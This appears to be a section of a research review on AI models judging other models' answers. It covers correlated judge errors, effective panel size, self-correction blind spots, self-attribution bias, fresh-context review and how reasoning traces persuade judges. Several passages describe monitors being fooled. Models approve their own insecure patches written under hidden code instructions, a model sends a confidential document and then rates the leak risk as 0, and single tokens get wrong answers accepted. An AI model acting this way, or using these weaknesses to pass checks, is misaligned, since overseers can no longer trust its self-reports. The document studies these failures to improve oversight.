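The two kinds of judge are more alike than they sound. The Decider is the language model Qwen3.8-27B with further training, and TypeSafe does not disclose Jev's training data. The human ratings are also debatable. Among Jev's 72 most confident errors on datasets with several raters per item, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. Some of the shared errors may therefore reflect a standard that the models applied but the raters did not. Even so, replacing a language model with a decision model does not guarantee an independent opinion.

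### Finding shared errors through contradictions

Gorbett's team shows that asking models about both a claim and its opposite sometimes reveals a shared error without an answer key. A program asks each model separately about two claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, both have accepted a false one. The share of claim pairs where this happens is a lower bound on how often the two models share an error.

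The test misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, since their answers are then consistent. After the researchers corrected for the models' bias toward answering "yes", contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written verdicts. The method also needs claims with exact opposites, which are easy to write for comparisons of numbers but harder for explanations or long arguments.

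### How many votes a panel is worth

A single judge may share the solver's mistakes, so a majority vote of several judges seems safer. The traditional argument for this is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If voters are each right more than half the time and make independent errors, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the panel grows and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the majority is right 78% of the time for a panel of three and 90% for a panel of nine. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the result worse, and a panel of nine is right 27% of the time.

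The theorem does not hold when voters make the same mistakes. Nine identical judges are no more accurate than one. Between these extremes, the effective number of votes estimates how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ],

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. The formula comes from survey statistics. Averaging k independent measurements divides their random variation by k, while correlation φ multiplies what remains by 1 + (k − 1)φ. The effective number is the size of an independent panel with the same remaining variation. As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand judges are worth no more than two votes.

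Kohli applied the formula in May 2026 to nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the total above 2.6 effective votes.

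The table shows the results for this test, known as MNLI, and three others. SNLI uses the same task with different sentences. In AlphaNLI, the judges choose which of two explanations fits a story better, and in RewardBench they choose the better of two responses. The last column comes from a simulation in which the judges keep their individual error patterns but err independently.

| Test | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Panel if errors were independent |
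|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI the panel did about as well as its best member, and on the other tests it did worse. Choosing judges from different model families gave little protection against shared mistakes. Correlations were only 0.047 higher for pairs from the same family than for other pairs, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 left the panel at 2.17 effective votes, and asking the judges to reason step by step reduced that number to 1.94.

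Unanimous verdicts were more reliable. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of those, whereas independent judges with similar accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Accepting the panel's answer only when all nine judges agreed would have given a catch rate of about 90%, but a false alarm rate of about 60%.

Some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable minority readings. One hundred people had labelled each MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI item, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct, but the samples were chosen to include many items with high disagreement. Ambiguity does not seem to be the whole explanation, however, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed.

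Adding many more judges to the same three sentence tasks made little difference. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models gave between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. The paper also shows that the number depends on the panel's purpose. When the aim was to reproduce the range of human opinion on each item, the 32 models were worth 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen human labels. When the researchers measured only how varied the models' departures from human opinion were, the figure rose to between 4.2 and 6.5. The often-quoted "two votes" therefore applies to right-or-wrong errors on particular tasks and is not a fixed property of language models.

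### The case for panels

Earlier results were more favourable to panels. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) combined three small models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, into a panel and compared it with GPT-4, then the usual choice of judge. They measured agreement with human graders by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. On three sets of questions the panel scored 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867, while GPT-4 scored 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830. The panel also cost less than a seventh as much to run.

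The judges in that experiment had the reference answers, so it tested how well they grade with a key, not whether they can find errors without one. GPT-4 also did unusually badly for a reason that had little to do with panels. Its score on the first set rose from 0.627 to 0.725 when the researchers told it not to "overthink". Haiku alone slightly beat the panel on the third set. In more recent tests by Laddha and colleagues, whose judges also had reference answers, the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge.

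But a user without an answer key doesn't know which judge is best. In Kohli's tests, the best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. The nine judges' average accuracy on MNLI was 67.5%, so the panel was about 4.5 points better than a judge chosen at random. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter judge did best on research tasks and a 14-billion-parameter one on programming, and the full panel did better than its members did alone. So a panel can be a sensible precaution against choosing a poor judge, even if it seldom does much better than the best one.

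A panel with a low effective number of votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, combined 21 judges, some of which were the same model with different prompts. Their effective number of votes was only about 2.6, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. Unlike in Kohli's tests, model family made a clear difference. The average correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, so a judge from a new family added more than another prompt for an existing model.

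Some of a panel's benefit may come from averaging out random errors, which does not require different models. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) had three samples of the same model discuss a piece of reasoning before reaching a verdict. With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, this scored 82.3 on a measure that balances both kinds of error, 13 points above the best single sample. Panels of different models scored roughly 80 to 84. The underlying model's ability limited the result, since the same procedure with the smaller Qwen3.6-27B scored only 72.5.

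Panels can also solve the problem themselves instead of judging a proposed solution. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different families each solve a problem once, then used their most common answer to select among 12 candidate solutions from one model. This method selected a correct answer on 56.7% of the 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 36.7% for a majority vote among the 12 candidates and 30.0% when the model scored its own candidates. None of the candidates was correct on the remaining problems, so the panel could not have selected more correct answers.

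The improvement was much smaller on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, where the panel raised accuracy from 33.3% to 35.9%. These scores are oddly low, because the panel included Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored more than 75% on the same test in the experiments by Sedoc's team. The gains may therefore not carry over to models with more room to reason.

Liu also found that all four models gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of a set of 500 mathematics problems, 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Liu attributes the last figure to MMLU-Pro's ten answer options, but random errors should match less often with ten options than with GPQA's four. Shared misconceptions or mistakes in the answer key seem more likely explanations.

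### Choosing the panel and weighting its votes

The most accurate judges don't always make the best panel, because a second strong judge adds little if it repeats the first one's errors. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that they would make the best panel of a given size if judges' errors were independent. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members. In all eight cases they found a panel that was 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, with errors that were 25% to 56% more diverse by their measure. They removed models ranked among the six most accurate and added models ranked fifteenth or lower. They used human labels to find these panels, so a user would need some labelled examples to do the same.

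Panels do not need to be large. Five of Kohli's nine judges provided 90% of the full panel's effective votes. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), performance on two tasks peaked with between five and eight judges and then declined slightly.

A majority vote counts two nearly identical judges as two separate pieces of evidence. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) estimate how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together and adjust for this when combining the votes. Their best method also allows the pattern to differ between items whose true label is "yes" and those whose true label is "no". It learns these patterns from the votes, without correct labels. The table shows its accuracy with six judges on three tasks.

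| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Vote that models correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a passage answers a question | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Whether a comment is toxic | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Whether a summary is accurate | 60% | 61% | 68% |

*CARE*, by Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), looks for hidden influences that affect several judges at once, such as a preference for long answers, and tries to separate them from the quality of the response. It reduced errors by up to 26.8% across 12 public datasets. One version assumes that quality has the strongest common effect on the judges' scores, so it could mistake a shared bias for quality if the bias had a stronger effect. A small set of human ratings can guard against this.

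Kohli is more pessimistic about better voting methods. Two established methods, which estimate each judge's reliability but ignore correlations between judges, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges. A third, which accounted for correlations, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a majority vote on AlphaNLI. Kohli argues that methods like *CARE* face the same limit, but did not test them. Balasubramanian and colleagues report gains of 8 to 10 points, which suggests that Kohli is too pessimistic for some tasks.

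Their method learned from 1,000 to 3,000 items per task, however, so it suits checking a large batch of similar answers rather than a single one. It also cannot supply knowledge that the whole panel lacks. On 51 of Kohli's 1,000 MNLI items, none of the nine judges chose the correct label, so no weighting of their votes could have selected it.

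## Judging an answer outside the conversation that produced it

A panel needs access to several models. A user with only one model can still have it judge an answer in a fresh context instead of in the conversation that produced it.

Putting the answer in a fresh context removes the history, but it also changes how the answer is labelled. The model receives one long text in which hidden markers label each part as coming from the user, the model, a tool or the developer's standing instructions. An answer that had the model's label in the original conversation has the user's label in the fresh context.

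*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) illustrates the effect with the sum 1 + 1 and the wrong reply "The answer is 3." When Tsui put this reply in the model's own turn, the model ended the turn without correcting it, but when the same words were in the user's message, the model replied that the answer was 2.

### Early attempts at self-correction

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, look for problems in the answer, and answer again. After two rounds, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 75.9% to 74.7% for GPT-3.5, from 95.5% to 89.0% for GPT-4, and from 62.0% to 36.5% for Llama 2. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. Earlier studies reported gains, but they used the answer key to stop as soon as an answer was right. With that help, GPT-3.5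 reached 84.3% on the mathematics problems.

Much of the harm came from false alarms, in which the model rejected a correct answer. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the mathematics problems, but it changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Huang's team suggest that asking a model to look for problems can push it towards another plausible answer. They did not test the same request in a new session, where it might also cause false alarms, so their experiment does not show that the conversation itself was the cause.

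Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, came closer to testing the effect of the conversation. Their method has four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that test the claims in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It revises the draft in the light of the answers.

"Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models" gives an example in which a model asked for politicians born in New York lists Hillary Clinton. When asked separately where she was born, the model correctly answers Chicago.

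The researchers varied what the model could see in the third step. In the "joint" version, it wrote the questions and their answers in one pass, with the draft in view. In the "two-step" version, a new prompt contained only the questions. In the "factored" version, each question had its own prompt. The table shows the share of listed names that were correct for Llama 65B, an open model from Meta.

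| Version | Easier lists | Harder lists |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 12% |
| Joint | 29% | 15% |
| Two-step | 36% | 21% |
| Factored | 32% | 22% |

Hiding the draft helped on both kinds of list, but giving each question its own prompt made no consistent difference. The two-step version also removed some correct names. On the easier lists, it reduced the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 and the average number of correct names from 0.59 to 0.38. It therefore removed roughly 77% of the wrong names and 36% of the correct ones, compared with 67% and 31% for the joint version.

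### The self-correction blind spot

Tsui measured the effect of position on a larger scale. In one condition, a planted error sits in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continues. In the other, the same error sits in the user's message, and the model writes a new reply. The measure is

blind spot = 1 − A_own / A_user,

where A_own is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the correct final answer when the error is in its own reply, and A_user is the same share when the error is in the user's message. If a model never recovers from the user's errors either, the blind spot counts as zero.

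The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that had no reasoning mode or had it switched off. The table shows their average recovery rates on three sets of questions. The last column gives the result when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own reply.

| Questions | Error in own reply | Error in user's message | Own reply plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
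| School mathematics | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

For school mathematics, these averages give a blind spot of 1 − 0.183/0.881, or 79%. Adding "Wait" shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models usually had the knowledge to correct the planted errors.

On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own reply, while Qwen3-14B recovered from 0.4%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately, had an average blind spot of 41.4%. Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some did slightly better with errors in their own replies.

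The two conditions differ in more than the label. When the error ("The answer is 3.") is in the model's own turn, the model can stop there because nobody has asked it to check anything, but when the error is in the user's message, the model has to reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the label from the effect of position in the conversation. The 64.5% therefore measures how often models fail to go back to an error unprompted, and a model asked to review its answer might do better.

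### Planted errors and the model's own errors

A less quoted result from the same paper is more relevant to cross-checking. Tsui took errors that three small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, had made themselves, rather than planted errors, and showed each model its own errors as if a user had supplied them. The models reached the correct answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. At that rate, they would correct about 9 to 22 of the 200 errors in the example of 1,000 answers.

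The 64.5% is the relative loss when an error moves from the user's message to the model's own reply, while the 4.3% to 10.8% is a recovery rate for errors already in the user's message. A fairer comparison uses recovery rates for both kinds of error. Qwen2.5-7B recovered from 89.5% of the errors planted in a user's message on school mathematics and 57.6% on the harder set, but from 6.4% of the errors in a collection of its own mathematical mistakes.

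Most of this gap probably comes from how the errors were selected. Experimenters can plant an error in a problem the model can solve, but a model's own errors occur on problems it has just failed to solve. If the model lacks the necessary knowledge, moving the text to another part of the conversation won't supply it. Difficulty also plays a part, since the collection includes competition problems. Even without the two hardest sources, though, the three models recovered from between 10.5% and 12.5% of their own errors, far below the rates for planted errors.

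The blind-spot formula is uninformative for a model's own errors. The model left all of them uncorrected, so A_own is zero and the blind spot is 100%, even if changing the position corrects only one answer in a hundred.

The low recovery rates may understate what a judge could catch, because Tsui counted a success only when the model reached the correct answer, and a judge can reject an answer without knowing the right one. But some of the recoveries might also have happened if the model had tried the question again. Larger models may do better. For the models tested, the result suggests that position in the conversation explains only a small part of why their errors go uncorrected.

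### Moving one claim to another role

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong step in the model's thoughts, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and told the model to audit its reasoning. Tsui's main test included no such request. In some conditions they also repeated the wrong step in a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory. They counted how often the model explicitly flagged the step as wrong. The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and problem type, with 30 tasks in each.

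At least one of these labels significantly raised the rate of explicit corrections in 10 of the 12 combinations, by 23 to 93 percentage points. On mathematics problems, Llama-3.3-70B flagged none of the wrong steps when it received only the request to audit, but 86.7% when the step also appeared as a memory entry.

Repeating a wrong step might draw attention to it whatever the label. To test this, the researchers repeated the step inside the model's own thoughts, which raised the rate by only 6.7 points. With Qwen2.5-72B, putting brackets or neutral tags around the step raised the rate from 16.7% to 40.0% at most, while the memory label raised it to 70.0%. So part of the effect comes from setting the step apart from the surrounding text, and part from the label itself.

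Final answers hardly improved. The models often recalculated the right value without mentioning the wrong step, so the label mainly affected whether they reported the error. That is more useful to someone who relies on a model's reports than to someone who only needs the correct result. The procedure is not a check on its own, because the experimenters had to know which step was wrong to repeat it. They also kept only tasks on which the model had failed to correct the error unprompted, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use.

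### Self-attribution bias

Asking for a score comes closer to what a judge does in practice. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate code and other actions in three formats:

- **Same turn:** the model writes the code and rates it in a single reply.
- **Next turn:** the model writes the code, and the user then asks for a rating.
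- **Fresh context:** the user presents the code in a new session and asks for a rating.

Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate the same action as more correct or less risky when the conversation implies that the model produced it.

In one test, models wrote patches for real software problems, and the researchers ran each project's tests to find out which patches worked. The models' ratings of the patches had an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same turn. This means an incorrect patch was ranked above a correct one about 1% of the time in a fresh context and about 10% of the time in the original conversation. These figures seem to come from a single model, probably GPT-5, but the bias appeared in at least some settings for all ten models.

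The bias mainly raised the ratings of patches that did not work. With a fixed approval threshold, it would therefore lower the catch rate more than it affected the false alarm rate. In another test, hidden instructions in the code led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when they judged it in the original conversation. In extreme cases from a simulation of office email, Claude Opus 4 rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 after sending the document itself.

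Merely stating who wrote the code had little effect. In a fresh context, average ratings typically stayed within half a point on the ten-point scale whether the model was told that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author. A user who asks for the rating in a new session therefore doesn't need to disguise where the answer came from.

Allowing Claude Sonnet 4 to reason for longer did not consistently reduce the bias either. This is compatible with the small blind spots that Tsui found in reasoning models, because those models were still working on the problem and could change their approach, while Khullar's were rating work they had already finished.

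The bias was strongest when the model had written the text itself. When the researchers placed another model's patches in the judge's own turn, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tests a self-checking system on examples it didn't write could therefore overestimate how well it will judge its own work.

This result also makes it less clear that the label is the cause. Tsui and Chen's team inserted text that the model had not written and still found large effects, possibly because their tests depended on whether the model volunteered a correction, while Khullar and colleagues asked directly for a score. The evidence is not fully consistent, because ratings also shifted in Khullar's computer-use scenarios, where the actions did not come from the model being tested.

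### Cross-Context Review

Song tested Cross-Context Review on whole documents. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 documents in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in total. The same model then reviewed every document three times under each of four conditions.

In the table, a finding counts as correct if a program matched it to a planted error. The last column gives F1, which combines the two rates, as a percentage.

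| Review | What the reviewer saw | Catch rate | Correct findings | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Document only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| One review in the same session | Full conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | Original prompt and document | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same session | Full conversation and first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

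The first version of the paper reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. Song later audited the records and found that the script that wrote the result files already contained, word for word, 92% of the findings from one run of the single same-session review. Song could not confirm that those findings were unedited model output and excluded the run. Without it, the fresh session was significantly better than only one alternative, the second review in the same session. Its remaining advantage over a single same-session review was 1.5 points, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if the two methods were equally good.

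Even the surviving result depends heavily on the first run, in which the fresh session scored 37.2% and the repeated review 18.7%. In the third run, they scored 23.7% and 23.9%. Another problem is that the same-session reviews were in Korean and the fresh ones in English. Working in English may have helped the model, but the matching program compared its English findings with Korean descriptions and may have missed some correct ones.

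Song suggests that a second look in the same session adds noise. The counts only partly support this, since the repeated review produced about as many findings as the single review (5.5 per document against 5.6), though fewer of them matched planted errors. Some of the unmatched findings in every condition may have been real flaws that Claude had introduced, in which case the table understates the share of correct findings.

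The experiment therefore suggests that a user who wants a second review should probably get it in a new session. It does not show that a new session works better than asking once in the original conversation. Khullar's results are stronger evidence for that, at least for code.

### Why the conversation affects the verdict

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. Developers usually train chat models on polished answers, which seldom contain a mistake followed by a correction. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in eight training sets. Typical examples from the five ordinary sets had none, while two large sets of reasoning traces had medians of 30 and 170 per example.

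Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces. On school mathematics, the model's recovery rate for errors in its own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. More than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of rechecking its work. This is good evidence that training can reduce the blind spot, but weaker evidence that missing corrections caused it, because the training could have worked without reversing the original cause.

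Another explanation is that text already in the context makes similar text more likely to follow. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small models that repeat a command immediately after seeing it fail. A clearer error message could help if the model misreads the original one. But if the model copies the command because it is in the context, rewording the message won't help, and the command has to be removed or blocked during generation. Dhuliawala's team also gave this tendency to repeat text in the context as the reason for hiding the draft.

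Copying cannot fully explain the effect, because a judge in a fresh context still reads the answer. The fresh context changes who appears to have written it. Tsui tested whether this matters by altering a model's internal activity to resemble its state when text comes from a user. With Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics, this raised recovery from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%. Recovery was 65.2% when the error really was in the user's message. The perceived source therefore seems to account for a substantial part of the effect, but not all of it. Adding "Wait" barely shifted the internal activity toward that state, so it must work in some other way.

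Song also points to the length of the conversation. Models often use information less reliably in long contexts, and a working session can exceed 50,000 tokens while the finished document has only about 5,000. Length may well make same-session review worse in long projects, but it cannot explain the blind spot on one-line sums. None of these experiments varied only the length of the conversation.

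The explanations lead to different expectations about newer models. If missing corrections in the training data were the whole cause, reasoning models should be mostly free of the problem. Khullar's results suggest that they still have it, at least when they rate finished work.

### What a fresh context cannot fix

A model has the same knowledge in a new session. If it gives 3 July as Adam Kalai's birthday, it has no more information about the date when a user pastes that answer into a new session. This may be why the models in Jin's medical-image experiment still favoured their own errors, even though they judged every answer in a fresh context.

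A fresh context can also remove information that the judge needs. If the user said early in the conversation that all prices should be in euros, a judge that sees only the final table can't tell that dollars are wrong. In Song's experiment, review in a fresh session caught 13% of the errors that concerned a document's intended setting, against 18% for a single review in the original session. Song did not test that difference for significance. The reviewer that received the original prompt, which could supply missing requirements, did no better overall.

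Some working systems choose what context to give a reviewer. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes Kleene, a code review system at the company GA technologies. It starts three types of reviewer without the conversation history. One type sees only the source code, another can consult outside sources, and the third reads the project's own review rules. *AutoResearch* (2026), a system that plans and runs machine-learning experiments, uses a critic that receives the hypothesis, the plan, the results and the evaluation criteria, but not the reasoning of the agent that did the work. Both systems are carefully designed, but neither paper isolates the effect of the fresh context.

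Song's own paper shows that repeated fresh reviews can miss errors. A new session reviewed the draft and found 15 errors, including two serious inconsistencies between the abstract and the tables, but it overlooked wrong or invented author names in 7 of the 15 references. A later session found those when it was given the task of checking the references. Both reviews missed that two figures credited to Tsui, which remained in the published version, do not appear in Tsui's paper. Song discovered this only by checking every citation against its source.

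## Showing the judge the reasoning or hiding it

A user who checks an answer in a fresh session has to decide whether to include the solver's reasoning. In answer-only judging, the judge receives the question and the final answer. In judging with the trace, it also receives the reasoning. The trace gives the judge more to inspect, but it may also persuade the judge to accept a wrong answer.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) gives two contrasting examples of the reasoning behind a wrong answer. Asked who the girl is in Green Day's "21 Guns" video, Qwen3-8B named Amanda Kessel, but the reference answer is Lisa Stelly. Its trace placed the song on the wrong album and included a consistent story about a fan named Kessel. Asked what year Toyota first came to the United States, the model answered 1958. Its trace noted that some sources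 give 1957, which is the reference answer, so a judge reading the trace would have a clue that the answer was wrong.

### Ten judges with and without the trace

Tu and colleagues used three Qwen3 models and the larger DeepSeek-V3.1 as solvers, and ten models from 2024 and 2025 as judges. They took 500 questions from each of four sets: Natural Questions (single-fact questions), HotpotQA, GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH500 (competition mathematics). The judges had to reply without reasoning first, saying "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not. A rejection here can therefore mean doubt as well as disagreement.

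The paper reports errors as shares of all answers. On Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B got 23.2% of the answers right and 76.8% wrong, so a judge that wrongly accepted 38.2% of all answers accepted 38.2/76.8, or 50%, of the wrong ones. The table shows the converted rates for Qwen3-8B.

| Judge | Catch rate, answer only | Catch rate, with trace | False alarm rate, answer only | False alarm rate, with trace |
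|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 14% | 16% | 4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 19% | 16% | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25% | 20% | 5% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23% | 8% | 10% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 42% | 26% | 6% | 6% |
| GLM-4-32B | 39% | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 81% | 43% | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55% | 77% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 92% | 9% | 44% |

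The seven weaker judges all caught fewer errors when shown the trace. Qwen3-8B, judging its own answers, accepted 50% of the wrong ones without the trace and 86% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer wrong answers with the trace (8%, down from 29%), but it also rejected more correct ones (44%, up from 9%).

In Tu and colleagues' tests, seeing the trace seems to have made Claude stricter without making it better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. They conclude that strong judges can partly use the trace as evidence, and Claude's verdicts did match the answer key more often with it (84.0% against 75.8%). But more than three quarters of the answers were wrong, so a judge could raise its score just by rejecting more answers. Claude's AUROC, which gives equal weight to correct and wrong answers, fell from 0.81 to 0.74 with the trace. Only DeepSeek-V3.1's AUROC improved, from 0.73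 to 0.76.

Greater strictness can still be worthwhile. If Claude's rates carried over to the example of 1,000 answers with 200 errors, showing it the trace would reduce the wrong answers it accepts from 57 to 15, but increase the correct answers it rejects from 76 to 352.

The extra false alarms may occur partly because a correct answer can rest on faulty reasoning. *Reasoning Jury* found flawed reasoning in some traces that ended in the right answer to a competition problem. A judge that rejects such an answer may be right about the reasoning, but the rejection is a false alarm if the user only wants to know whether the answer is correct.

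The results on HotpotQA were similar. Qwen3-8B accepted 46% of the wrong answers without the trace and 73% with it. GPT-4o accepted slightly fewer wrong answers with the trace, but its false alarm rate rose from 21% to 38%. The paper's figures for Claude on this set are unusable because they are inconsistent with one another and four of them are identical to those for Llama-3.1-8B.

The same experiment may help explain why models judge their own answers poorly in the original conversation. When Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B judged their answers immediately after giving them, they accepted about as many as they did when judging separately with the trace. They accepted fewer when judging separately without it. Qwen3-32B did not show this pattern.

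### Traces from a stronger solver

Even the strong judges did badly with traces from DeepSeek-V3.1. This solver answered 46.4% of the Natural Questions correctly, twice Qwen3-8B's share. The table shows how many of DeepSeek-V3.1's errors six judges caught.

| Judge | Catch rate, answer only | Catch rate, with trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 77% | 9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 2% |
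| GPT-4o | 83% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 82% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 37% |

Without the trace, all six judges caught a larger share of DeepSeek's errors than of Qwen3-8B's, so DeepSeek's wrong answers were not unusually convincing on their own. The trace must therefore account for most of the drop.

Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's traces look plausible and well organized even when the answer is wrong. A stronger solver may also leave fewer clues like the mention of 1957. The judges could not work out their own answers before replying, so they had little to check a persuasive trace against. The researchers did not test these explanations, but GPT-4o's results fit them. Showing GPT-4o the trace lowered the share of wrong answers it accepted by 2 percentage points when the solver was Qwen3-8B, but raised the share by 7 points for Qwen3-14B, 6 for Qwen3-32B and 70 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

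### Why agreement can rise on easy mathematics

On school mathematics, showing the trace brought a weak judge, Qwen3-8B, only slightly above the score it would have got by accepting every answer. Its verdicts agreed with the answer key 75.2% of the time without the trace and 94.6% with it, and 94.0% of the answers were correct.

With the trace, Qwen3-8B's agreement rose because its false alarm rate on correct answers fell from 24% to 0.2%. That is a real benefit to someone who was getting too many false alarms, but the judge also caught far fewer errors. Only 30 of the 500 answers were wrong, and it caught 18 of them without the trace and 4 with it.

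The researchers also made a set of 70 correct and 70 wrong answers to competition problems. On this set, Qwen3-8B's agreement fell from 67.9% to 57.9% when it saw the trace, and it accepted 59 of the wrong answers instead of 37. Agreement fell for five of the six judges tested. It rose for Llama-3.1-8B, from 52.9% to 63.6%, mainly because that model rejected fewer correct answers.

### How fluent reasoning persuades

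To find out what the judges were responding to, Tu and colleagues changed the traces but not the answers. They inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun in 365 days, to disrupt the reasoning. They then made one or more of these statements false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. The table shows the share of all answers that the judges accepted when the statements came at the start of the trace. In this sample of Natural Questions, 44.8% of the answers were correct.

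| Judge | Original trace | True statements added | All statements false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 47.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Since GPT-4o accepted only 18.4% of the answers after the true statements were added, it must have rejected at least 59% of the correct ones, and DeepSeek-V3.1 must have rejected at least 98%. False statements generally lowered acceptance further, but making more of the statements false had no consistent effect. Statements at the end of the trace lowered acceptance less, with GPT-4o accepting 39.2% of the answers when the true statements came last.

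These results show that judges can change their verdicts for reasons unrelated to the answer. They are weaker evidence about fluency. A judge might reasonably distrust a trace that opens with the boiling point of water because it looks like the output of a malfunctioning system.

Other experiments also suggest that the appearance of reasoning affects judges' decisions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of judges that score answers during model training, reports that a single symbol or generic opening phrase can be enough to get a response accepted. When wrong responses used such tricks, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them on average and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested OpenAI's o4-mini on planted errors. Steps full of procedural words such as "substitute" and "cancel" were over-represented among the errors it missed, as were steps with concrete mathematical expressions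 among those it caught.

People seem to be less easily persuaded by reasoning traces than the weak judges were. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) asked high school graduates whether answers to hard science and mathematics problems were correct. Half of the answers were wrong. When shown a trace, participants accepted 76% of the correct answers, compared with 61% without one. The published figures imply that they accepted about 55% of the wrong answers with a trace and 53% without.

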